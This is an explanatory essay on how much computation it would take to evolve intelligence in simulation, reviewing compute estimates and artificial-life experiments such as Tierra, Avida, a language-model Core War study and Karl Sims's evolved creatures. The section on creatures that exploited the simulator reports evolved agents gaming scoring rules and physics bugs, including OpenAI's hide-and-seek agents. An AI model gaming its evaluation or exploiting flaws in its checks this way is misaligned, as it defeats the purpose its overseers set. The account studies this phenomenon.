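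Simulating a world of about video-game quality may well take no more computation than simulating the brains in it. Suppose the world gets the same amount as the brains, 10²⁵ operations for each simulated second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get 2 × 10¹² FLOPS, as much as four computers running Minecraft. That should be enough for decent physics and graphics, and it would only double the total. The programmers could reduce the computation by using a smaller planet or leaving out detail where no animal is present.

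This works for deer and wolves because there are few of them in each square, but it may not work for worms. With 10²¹ worms, each square would hold 200 million, and each worm's share of the budget would be 10,000 FLOPS, which has to cover the soil, the chemical trails and the other worms it runs into. Animals, water and air also cross from one square to the next, so the computers would have to exchange data constantly, which could slow the run badly even if it added few operations.

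Whether this matters depends on the size of the error. In a conversation that Sempere reports, Misha Yagudin said roughly that an extra 10% for the environment is within the model's precision, a tenfold increase would be a mistake, and a factor of ten billion would be a disaster. Cotra expected the brains to take most of the computation, partly because programs that play video games already take about as much computation as the games do. Jennifer Lin, another critic of the anchor, thinks the environment could take a significant share of the computation, but does not expect it to hold the technology back, given how good virtual reality already is. Lin adds that the simulation must include the bodies that connect brains to their surroundings, and must let evolution select from at least as wide a range of brain designs as it did in nature.

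Sempere suggested finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then estimating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying this and gave up. They could not decide how fine the detail should be, how much of the planet to include or which uneventful stretches of history to cut. A smaller planet, for example, has fewer habitats and animals, and therefore fewer mutations. The deeper problem they noticed is that guessing at a world that needs less computation removes the anchor's main attraction, which is that it depends on what evolution actually took.

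### Limits from sunlight

Another approach uses energy instead of counting animals. Living things need energy to compute, and nearly all of it comes from the Sun, so the Earth's energy supply limits how much computing evolution can have involved.

The researcher Ege Erdil calculated this limit with Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information:

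*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number in physics, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. Erdil then made deductions:

- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
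- 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP probably takes that many erasures
- 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems are much less efficient than the limit
- 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution.

Together these reduce the total by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10¹³. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, near the cautious end of the range, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

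Only the temperature correction comes directly from physics. Without the other three corrections, the limit is about 10⁵⁴ erasures, which would not rule out even Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure. The method also limits only the computing that living things did, not what it would take to simulate them. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as it does for a cup of water.

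Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by using the efficiency of a human brain instead of that of Landauer's ideal computer. A joule used by a human brain surely produces more computing than the average joule of sunlight, so assuming that all the Earth's energy went into computing at a brain's efficiency should still give too high a figure. They report an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ if they count the energy used by the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

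Ahuja and Schmidt's totals do not seem to follow from the method they describe. A brain uses about 20 watts, and Cotra estimates that it performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Multiplying by 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year and by a billion years gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, over three million times their figure. A large deduction for sunlight whose energy never reaches a brain would explain the difference, but the formulas in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, have no separate term for it. They published the work as an unpolished draft, and their two limits are not a good reason to lower the anchor.

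A better deduction starts from the roboticist Alan Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), which adds up the sunlight that plants, algae and bacteria have captured since photosynthesis began and gets 5.7 × 10³⁰ joules. If animals had used all of that energy for thinking, as efficiently as people do, they would have done about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. This upper limit is close to Erdil's figure and well above Cotra's.

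### The energy cost of artificial evolution

Winfield wanted to challenge the assumption, which he found in Chalmers among others, that artificial evolution would play a large part in producing superhuman AI. He expected the energy required to be prohibitive. His upper limit for the energy nature used to evolve humans is the captured sunlight, which equals 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). By comparison, the whole human economy used 539 exajoules in 2010.

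For a lower limit, Winfield counted only our direct ancestors. He divided the line from single cells to people into seven stages, and for each he multiplied the energy an individual uses before it reproduces by the number of generations and the population size. For early mammals, for example, he assumed 10,000 individuals over 750 million generations. His total is 8,000 exajoules, but the entries in his table multiply out to about 790, a tenth of that. At the 2010 rate, humans would use 790 exajoules in a year and a half, and the energy in the upper limit in ten billion years.

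Nearly all of that gap comes from uncertainty about how much of the rest of life was necessary. The lower limit leaves out insects and flowering plants, although our ancestors ate both. Predators, prey, parasites and food plants all shaped one another, and Winfield thinks it is almost certainly impossible to say which of them human intelligence could have evolved without.

His estimate for artificial evolution starts from ordinary practice in robotics. The most complex evolved robot controllers of the time had perhaps 100 artificial neurons, somewhat fewer than a nematode. To evolve one, a workstation might test 100 simulated robots in each of 1,000 generations, which takes ten hours and 9 million joules, or 90 joules per test. Winfield writes the total as

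*E* = *g* × *p* × *e*

where *g* is the number of generations, *p* the size of the population and *e* the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. A creature with as many connections between neurons as a human brain might raise *e* by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10¹². With the same 100,000 tests, the bill would be about 0.1 to 10 exajoules, at most around 2% of the world's energy use in 2010.

Nobody expects 100,000 tests to be enough, though that number sounds almost feasible. Clever creatures need longer tests, since it takes more than a minute to find out whether something can plan. Winfield also believes that complex creatures will evolve only alongside other evolving species, so the simulation would have to include whole ecosystems. His computer figures are out of date because they come from 2014 hardware. But his formula is still useful because it separates the resources each creature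 requires, which better chips reduce, from the number of creatures, which they do not.

### Could shortcuts save a factor of a million?

Crystal Nights falls short by a factor of a million because the imaginary speed-up provides 10³⁵ FLOP, while Cotra's estimate is 10⁴¹. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo lists several ways to close this gap but gives a figure for only one.

One way to reduce the computation is to start with advanced animals, such as large-brained land creatures that reproduce sexually. Kokotajlo thinks this could plausibly reduce it by a factor of at least ten or a hundred. The reduction could be far larger if the creatures were advanced enough. Suppose the world started with 100,000 animals as clever as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, each with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the figure Cotra uses for people. Simulating them for the 6 million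 years since the two lines split would take about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is within the budget and five million times less than Cotra's total. Winfield's estimate would be lower still, since he guesses that only 1,000 of our ancestors were alive at a time during this stage.

Nobody knows how to program a simulated ape to start from, and a programmer who could would already have solved most of the problem. Starting from a simpler animal leaves evolution more to do, so it saves less computation. The estimate also leaves out the computation for every other species and for the simulated world.

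Kokotajlo also suggests giving the creatures "magic traits". They might come back to life after dying, or pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring so that each generation has less to relearn. Large brains would use very little energy, and no skull or birth canal would limit their size. This would remove an obstacle to evolving large brains, but the computer would still have to simulate every neuron. If extra neurons used almost no energy, the animals could evolve ones that do little for them, which would add to the computation. For that reason alone, a designer would probably want to keep some penalty for extra neurons.

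The programmers could also intervene. They might end wasteful contests such as the race for larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, or disturb a species that has got stuck rather than wait for a change in the climate to do it. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of it acts on contests like the one between parasites and immune systems. A higher mutation rate helps only up to a point, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful.

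The last saving on the list comes from the food-dispensing puzzles. Kokotajlo compares them to dog breeding, in which human selection changed wolves far faster than evolution in the wild would have. But breeders mostly sorted and combined variation that wolves and early dogs already had, and they produced new sizes, coats and temperaments but not a new kind of mind. Puzzles might quickly produce the cleverest animals that the existing genes allow, and then progress would again have to wait for new mutations. Shulman and Bostrom add a more modest saving, testing what an animal can do without simulating its whole life.

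If starting with advanced animals cuts the computation by a factor of 100, the other measures together have to cut it by a further factor of 10,000. Three measures that each cut it by a factor of a little over 20 would be enough, provided the reductions multiply. They may not, because starting with advanced animals and rewarding intelligence both shorten the same stretch of evolution, so multiplying the two reductions could count some of the saving twice.

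Shulman and Bostrom, who had much the same list in mind, could find no basis for even a rough estimate of the total saving. They wrote that it might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). Crystal Nights needs a saving of a million, or six orders of magnitude, so five would leave it ten times short and ten would be more than enough. It is therefore reasonable to hope for a saving of a million, but nobody has shown how to get it.

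### Compared with the computers of 2026

No one has achieved the trillionfold speed-up. Without it, a project would need 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation as Grok 4's training run to meet Cotra's full estimate. The research institute Epoch AI lists that run, by xAI, as the largest it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more, but companies rarely publish the figure.

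The largest known AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. Running continuously, it would need about two trillion years to do 10⁴¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the five leading AI developers together had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the developers pooled all their chips, they would need 500 billion years.

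However, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from the computation used to train Grok 4 to each total.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years if runs keep growing fivefold | Years on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
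| Budget for Crystal Nights | 10³⁵ | 2 × 10⁸ | 12 | 48 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 | 83 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end (corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 21 | 85 |
| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 26 | 106 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 35 | 143 |
| Every molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 48 | 192 |

The fivefold trend cannot last for twenty years. Most of it comes from spending, which has grown 3.5-fold a year. Twenty more years of that growth would multiply the cost of a training run by nearly 80 billion. The industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that building much faster would require dramatic economic changes. The supply of computing capacity also appears to be growing more slowly than the largest runs have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold over a year.

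The fixed-budget column is a safer guide for a project that is unlikely to become the world's largest industry, but it also assumes that chips can keep improving for most of a century. Energy is another limit. In late 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would take about 200 million times all the energy that people used in 2010. Even if chips reached Landauer's limit at room temperature, the computation would take between 50 and 500 years of the world's energy use, based on Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a large reversible computer.

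As a forecast for AI in general, the anchor now looks much too high. Grok 4's training took about as much computation as Cotra assigns to 50 seconds of animal life. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison for GPT-4, whose training equals about two seconds, and remarked that anyone who followed the anchor blindly would expect such a system to do no more than a nematode can. Other critics had objected to the method itself. Marius Hobbhahn would cut the anchor's weight to 3%, because modern training methods are more efficient than evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky would discard all the biological comparisons, since new ideas can change how much computation a task needs. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the method to predicting the first spaceship from the trend in the size of ships.

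These objections are less help to someone who intends to evolve intelligence. Efficient training methods are a reason to expect AI sooner by some other route, but they reduce the computation evolution needs only if the agents use them to learn during their lives. New ideas could help, but they would have to be about evolution. The project most needs a way to get the same result from far fewer creatures, because at 10⁴¹ operations even ideal conventional chips would use as much energy as the world uses in decades.

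## What happened when self-copying programs were left to evolve?

In the best-known experiment, programs that could only copy themselves soon gave rise to parasites, defences against them and much faster ways of copying. But the individual programs never became much more complex, and evolution always stopped eventually. In a later system, programs evolved a complicated ability, but only when the experimenters also rewarded simpler abilities.

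### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray was an ecologist who had studied tropical vines before he turned to computers. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he wanted to recreate the Cambrian explosion rather than the origin of life. The Cambrian explosion was a burst of evolution in which dozens of major animal groups appeared.

His system, Tierra, is a virtual computer that runs inside a real one, so its programs cannot escape and spread as viruses. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of the soup and has its own virtual processor. Other programs can read or run the code in that block but cannot write to it. The processors take turns, and processor time serves as energy, because a program needs it to copy itself. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue.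 New programs join at the bottom and move up when they make errors, so old and faulty programs tend to be deleted first.

Mutations happen in two ways. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it runs, and it flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

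In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. Ray reduced this problem by designing a language with only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Most machine languages specify where to jump with a numerical address, but Tierra uses patterns. Two of its instructions do nothing when run and serve as the symbols 0 and 1. If the pattern 0001 follows a jump instruction, the system searches in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and the processor continues from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to each other when their shapes match.

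The first program, called the ancestor, had 80 instructions. Ray had written it to debug the system, and it could only copy itself. It found the patterns marking its two ends, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and the copy got its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps, where a step is one instruction run by a processor.

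### Parasites and their enemies

A run begins with a single ancestor. After about 400,000 steps, the soup contains some 375 programs and the reaper starts removing them. Parasites usually appear within the first few million steps, and a single mutation can lead to one. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copying procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. A mutation in the third symbol turns the first pattern into the second, so the mutant finds a false end and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring inherits only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying procedure.

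The offspring can still reproduce if a complete program is nearby. When it calls the missing procedure, the system finds the right pattern in the neighbour, and the offspring's processor runs the neighbour's code. This parasite does its host no direct harm, but it has less code to copy and competes with the host for space. If hosts become scarce, many parasites have no copying code within reach. Their failed calls count as errors and move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

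Some programs also evolved resistance to parasites. Programs of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. In a separate test, one of these programs quickly eliminated the 45-instruction parasite. A 51-instruction descendant of that parasite could live alongside the resistant program.

Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite's processor entered a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the location and length stored in the processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each depended on its neighbour to pass its processor back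 to the right place. Finally, cheats of only 27 instructions got in between these neighbours and captured the processors as they were being passed back.

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992), Ray's fuller account of the experiments, reports that the whole arms race took a billion steps, which the larger computers he used could run in about 17 hours. Nobody had programmed any of these relationships. Parasites also helped to preserve variety. When Ray turned off mutation and let hosts of 20 different lengths compete, eight lengths survived. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 16 survived, including the parasite.

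### Why the programs shrank

Ray could set how a program's processor time depended on its length. In many runs every program got the same number of steps per turn, so a shorter program finished copying itself sooner and left more descendants. The ancestor could become much shorter, because 48 of its 80 instructions were only symbols in patterns.

In a separate set of runs, Ray measured how far the programs could shrink. The shortest had 22 instructions and could copy itself in 146 steps, nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. In other runs the programs never got below 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued, so evolution did not reliably find the shortest program even for this simple task.

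Some programs became more complex as they got shorter. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop", and it reduced the steps needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. The code was so muddled that Ray doubted a human would have written it.

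When Ray gave programs time in proportion to their length, they no longer had to be short. They stayed at around 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over, and he never saw these populations grow much larger. When he favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, although in one run they passed 23,000.

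Longer programs also suffer more copying errors. At Ray's usual settings, roughly 3% to 8% of an 80-instruction program's copies contain an error, while a 1,000-instruction program's copies average between 0.4 and 1 error each. Two populations died out soon after their programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suspected that hardly any of the programs could still copy themselves accurately. A world meant to evolve large genomes therefore needs more accurate copying as the genomes grow.

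More accurate copying would not have given the programs anything new to do. The soup was uniform, and processor time and space were the only resources. Programs could gain by copying faster, using another program's copying code or protecting their own. They gained nothing by remembering an event or calculating a sum. Ray had hoped that the programs would keep creating new problems for one another, so that complexity would lead to more complexity. They did create new problems, but all of them involved copying.

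In 1991 Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended. Nine years later, he wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long creative period it "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community as a whole may have become more complex before then, but the individual programs generally had not. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998), Ray was unsure of the reason. The experiments were certainly tiny and short compared with life on Earth, but computers might also be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry.

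### Tierra on a network

Ray did not expect that making the same world larger would end the stall. He noticed that much of life's complexity arose in a few major transitions, and that the richest evolution followed the transition from single cells to bodies with many kinds of cell. His equivalent of such a body was a program with several processors running the same genome at once. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, added two instructions that made this possible. They started with a program in which two processors each copied half of the genome. Programs with more processors evolved, up to the system's limit, but all the processors did the same job.

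Ray developed Network Tierra at the ATR laboratories in Japan to produce processors with different jobs. It ran in the background on many computers and paused on any computer whose owner was using it. The available processor time therefore varied by place and hour, so a program could gain by finding an idle computer. For an early trial, described in *A network experiment*, institutions around the world offered to lend computers, including 20 workstations in Lausanne.

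*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes a new ancestor that was far more elaborate than the old one. It had ten "cells", each with its own processor. Two cells handled reproduction. The other eight each gathered data about a different computer, and together they worked out which was the best place to send the offspring. Ray counted cells as different types if they ran different sets of instructions. The ancestor had two types, and the experiment would succeed if a third evolved.

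A third cell type did evolve when the sensory cells split into two groups, which divided the original work between them. Some new types arose when a piece of code was duplicated and the two copies took on different functions, as often happens with genes in nature. Ray saw this as the first sign that the system could produce the kind of complexity that appeared in the Cambrian explosion. It was a small step, since Ray himself had written the code for sensing, comparing and moving, and evolution had only divided one of those jobs in two. He wrote that, as of 2000, no evolved program had ever contained more than a few thousand bits of genetic information. He also saw no evidence on whether digital evolution could come close to natural evolution or would fall short by a factor of ten billion.

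### Avida and the EQU experiment

In Avida, which followed Tierra, programs earn extra processor time by computing logic functions, so they can benefit from doing something besides copying. Each program has its own memory, so parasites cannot run a neighbour's copying code as they did in Tierra. A program's basic allowance of processor time is proportional to its length, which removes most of the advantage of being short.

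In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution can produce an ability that depends on many parts working together. Programs could read strings of 32 zeros and ones, combine them and output the result. They earned a reward if all 32 digits of the output were correct for any of nine functions.

| Function | The output is 1 wherever | Processor time multiplied by |
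|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first input is 1 or the second is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first input is 1 and the second is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 32 |

A program can earn each reward once in its life, and the rewards multiply. A program that performs all nine functions therefore gets about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. The only logical instruction in Avida's language is NAND, so programs must build the other functions from it. EQU is the hardest because it takes at least five NAND operations, along with instructions that move the data. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write had 19 instructions.

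The main experiment had 50 populations. Each started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not compute any of the functions. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying and the other 35 were filler. After nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the original program's copying speed, 23 populations had evolved EQU.

Another 50 populations were still rewarded for EQU but not for the eight simpler functions, and none of them evolved EQU. They had more chances to find it, because they reproduced faster and tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the main experiment. Their genomes tended to be shorter, which may have been part of the problem, since genomes usually grew before EQU appeared.

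The team also removed the reward for just one or two of the simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible ways to do this. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% in the main experiment. It evolved at least once in all 36 set-ups, so no single function or pair of functions was essential.

To find out how the simpler functions helped, Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of one successful population, mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, in a program with 60 instructions. EQU needed 35 of them, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. Nearly all of the necessary instructions were already in place, and one last mutation made them work together. Eighteen of the 111 steps reduced the program's fitness. The step just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half because it destroyed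 the ability to compute NAND. When the team reversed that mutation, the program could no longer compute EQU.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good defence of evolution as a search method, because when the intermediate steps were useful, mutation and selection followed routes that nobody had planned and built a function that depended on dozens of instructions.

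But somebody still has to choose which intermediate steps to reward. Avida's designers could do this because they already knew how to build EQU from NAND. They listed the functions in between and set the reward for each according to its difficulty. Nobody could write such a list for intelligence. The same problem would arise with the food-dispensing monoliths in Crystal Nights as with the populations that were rewarded only for EQU. If even the easiest puzzle were too hard for every mutant, no creature would earn food from the monoliths, and they would have no effect on evolution.

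Removing one or two rewards did little harm, which is encouraging because it suggests that the designers of a world may not need to find the right steps as long as they provide plenty of them. In nature, the physical environment and other living things provided these steps. A rich enough simulation might do the same, but Avida cannot test this because its list of rewards ends with EQU. The lineage the team traced eventually performed all nine functions, and after that no new function would have earned it a reward.

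### Core War with a language model

Recent work has returned to programs that fight in shared memory. Core War, a game from 1984, puts programs called warriors into a memory of typically 8,000 cells, and the last one still running wins. Warriors can overwrite anything, including each other's code. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve because Redcode, the game's language, has so many possible instructions. Its instructions contain numbers, so there are about 10¹¹ of them, compared with 32 in Tierra. People have since evolved good warriors by random mutation, but mostly for much smaller memories.

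Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, replaced random mutation with a language model. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They gave it a short manual for Redcode and an existing warrior, and told it to make changes that might improve the warrior. Larger models did not do noticeably better in early tests. Dharna, Lu and Clune had similarly used language models in 2025 to write competing strategies for games, such as one where a pursuer chases an evader.

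This is evolution with a fitness function. In each battle, the surviving warriors share points equally at every moment, so a warrior scores well by lasting a long time and by eliminating others early. The experimenters' software does the copying. It also sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. When the team kept only the best warrior overall, the results were clearly worse.

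The team first evolved warriors against 294 human-written ones, one fixed opponent at a time. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 27.9% of them, because it had specialised in its own opponent. It still did far better than a warrior the model wrote in a single attempt, which beat only 1.7% on average.

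They then set up an arms race, evolving a new warrior in each round to defeat the winners of all the earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the warriors became better on average against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one of the best beat about 80% of these opponents. When new warriors faced only the latest winner, many cycles arose in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Facing up to ten past winners reduced these cycles by 77%.

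As the arms race made the warriors more capable, warriors from different runs came to perform more alike against the same opponents, although their code remained as different as before. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. They compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Within each run, the warriors' behaviour also changed less and less from round to round, partly because each new winner joined a growing list of opponents and so changed the challenge less.

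Unlike Tierra's programs, these warriors competed only against a fixed set of past winners, which could not adapt in response. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together in one world, which would be much closer to Tierra.

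## What happened when bodies and brains evolved in three-dimensional worlds?

When experimenters scored creatures on a task such as swimming, skilled and often lifelike movement evolved within hours, but little else did. When creatures only had to survive and reproduce, some evolved to look for food, flee from attackers and follow one another, though many populations survived with much simpler behavior. In both kinds of world, creatures also evolved to exploit errors in the simulation.

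### Karl Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks in a world with simulated physics. Earlier researchers had mostly evolved controllers for stick figures they had designed themselves. Sims instead started from random genomes and let bodies and brains evolve together.

A creature's genome was a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point described one kind of body part, including its size, joint type and how far the joint could bend. Each arrow specified where to attach the next part, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. The program built a creature by starting at one point and following the arrows. An arrow from a point back to itself produced a chain of similar segments, like a snake's body, and two arrows to the same point produced a pair of similar limbs. A single mutation could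 therefore lengthen every leg. Mutations could also add new points, so the genome could grow.

The brain was part of the same graph. Each point contained a small circuit of sensors, neurons and muscles. The sensors responded to joint angles, touch or light, and each neuron performed one of 23 functions, such as adding its inputs, storing a value or producing a steady rhythm. Whenever the program copied a limb, it copied the circuit too. One swimmer had four similar flippers, each with a copy of the same paddling circuit, so evolution had to find that circuit only once. Neurons that belonged to no limb could coordinate the whole body.

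The physics included gravity, friction and collisions. For water, Sims switched off gravity and added drag on moving surfaces, without simulating the water. Each creature had about ten simulated seconds to swim, walk, jump or move towards a light, and its score was its speed or the height of its jump. A population usually had 300 creatures. The best 60 survived each generation and together produced 240 offspring, with higher scorers producing more. About 40% of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined two. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors and tested at most 30,000 creatures.

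Many of the swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, and some wound through the water like snakes. On land, creatures shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. When creatures were scored on following a light, some evolved fins that steered them towards it. Selecting for jumping produced less variety. The population within a single run tended to become uniform, so Sims got his variety by starting many separate runs and keeping the best creatures from each. A single world left to itself would probably not have produced the same variety.

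Sims also made creatures compete. Two of them started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If *d₁* and *d₂* are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score was

*f₁* = 1 + (*d₂* − *d₁*)/(*d₁* + *d₂*)

If one creature finished one metre from the cube and its opponent finished three metres from it, the first would score 1.5 and the second 0.5. Creatures could therefore raise their scores by keeping the opponent away from the cube as well as by reaching it. Some pushed their opponents aside, some covered the cube with their bodies, and one pinned its smaller opponent to the ground. In some runs the lead switched many times as each side evolved a way to counter the other's latest strategy, while in others one side never evolved an effective counter.

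Most of these creatures made the same movements whatever the opponent did. A few used their light sensors to follow the cube. When Sims matched the best creatures from different runs against one another, an arm-like creature that tracked the cube nearly tied for first place with a two-armed one that quickly batted the cube to one side. He suspected that it was easier for a population to adapt over generations than for evolution to produce individuals that adapt. With only one or two species in the contest, a fixed routine that beat the current opponent was enough. He hoped that competition among more species would favor individuals that could adjust to different opponents.

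Other researchers later repeated this work on ordinary computers. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, by Taylor and Massey, describes several of these projects, including their own. Framsticks, which Maciej Komosinski and Szymon Ulatowski have developed since the 1990s, builds its creatures from sticks with muscles, sensors and a neural network. Users can score the creatures or let them compete for food.

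### Creatures that exploited the simulator

Sims scored his first land creatures on their average speed along the ground, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to travel further. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes this story. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse into a stable position before measuring its speed. His project page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a video with outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

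Unlike the towers, which exploited only the scoring, other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and Sims's first method became inaccurate when something moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly, and the errors added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

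Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, since small bodies seemed less likely to cause errors. Robots then evolved to have only a few cells. During the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a force that required no energy from the robot. The robots used this force to vibrate across the floor. The team had to set a larger minimum size, increase the damping at the ground and change the rule for choosing the time step.

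This is a serious risk for a simulated planet that has to save computation, because it would rely on the same kind of shortcut. If a creature's body or position affects how accurately the computer simulates it, mutations that reduce the accuracy can spread whenever the errors help the creature. In the experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, someone eventually looked at the winners and fixed the fault. Nobody could watch every creature in a world of billions, and a whole food web might come to depend on energy from a simulation error before anyone noticed. Creatures that can get energy by twitching don't need to find food, let alone plan ahead.

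To avoid this, the physics must be consistent and must not let any creature get energy for nothing, but it doesn't have to be realistic. Hahm's design would close one kind of loophole by requiring a parent to eat every atom that goes into its offspring. Using a ready-made physics engine does not remove the risk. Taylor and Massey found deficiencies in the engines available to them, and the hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI trained in 2019 also exploited their game's physics.

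Creatures can also find a way around a test of intelligence. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn which objects are safe to eat. They changed which objects were safe in every generation, so that no network could inherit the answer. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks ignored nearly everything they sensed. The program had always alternated food and poison, and these networks ate every other item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem. The food-dispensing puzzles in Crystal Nights would have to stay free of such patterns, including ones the designers had not noticed, for as long as the world ran.

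### Evolving bodies that learn

Sims's creatures inherited the strengths of their connections and could not change them through experience. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved only the bodies of their creatures, and each creature had to learn to control its body from scratch.

Each body consisted of a round head and cylindrical limbs. Mutations could add or remove limbs, change their length and density, or alter the joints, but the left and right sides had to match. This symmetry made balancing easier to learn and still allowed about 10¹⁸ different bodies with fewer than ten limbs. Each creature learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to rewards more likely. Its fitness was its average reward at the end of training. Offspring inherited the parent's body, with mutations,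 but nothing the parent had learned.

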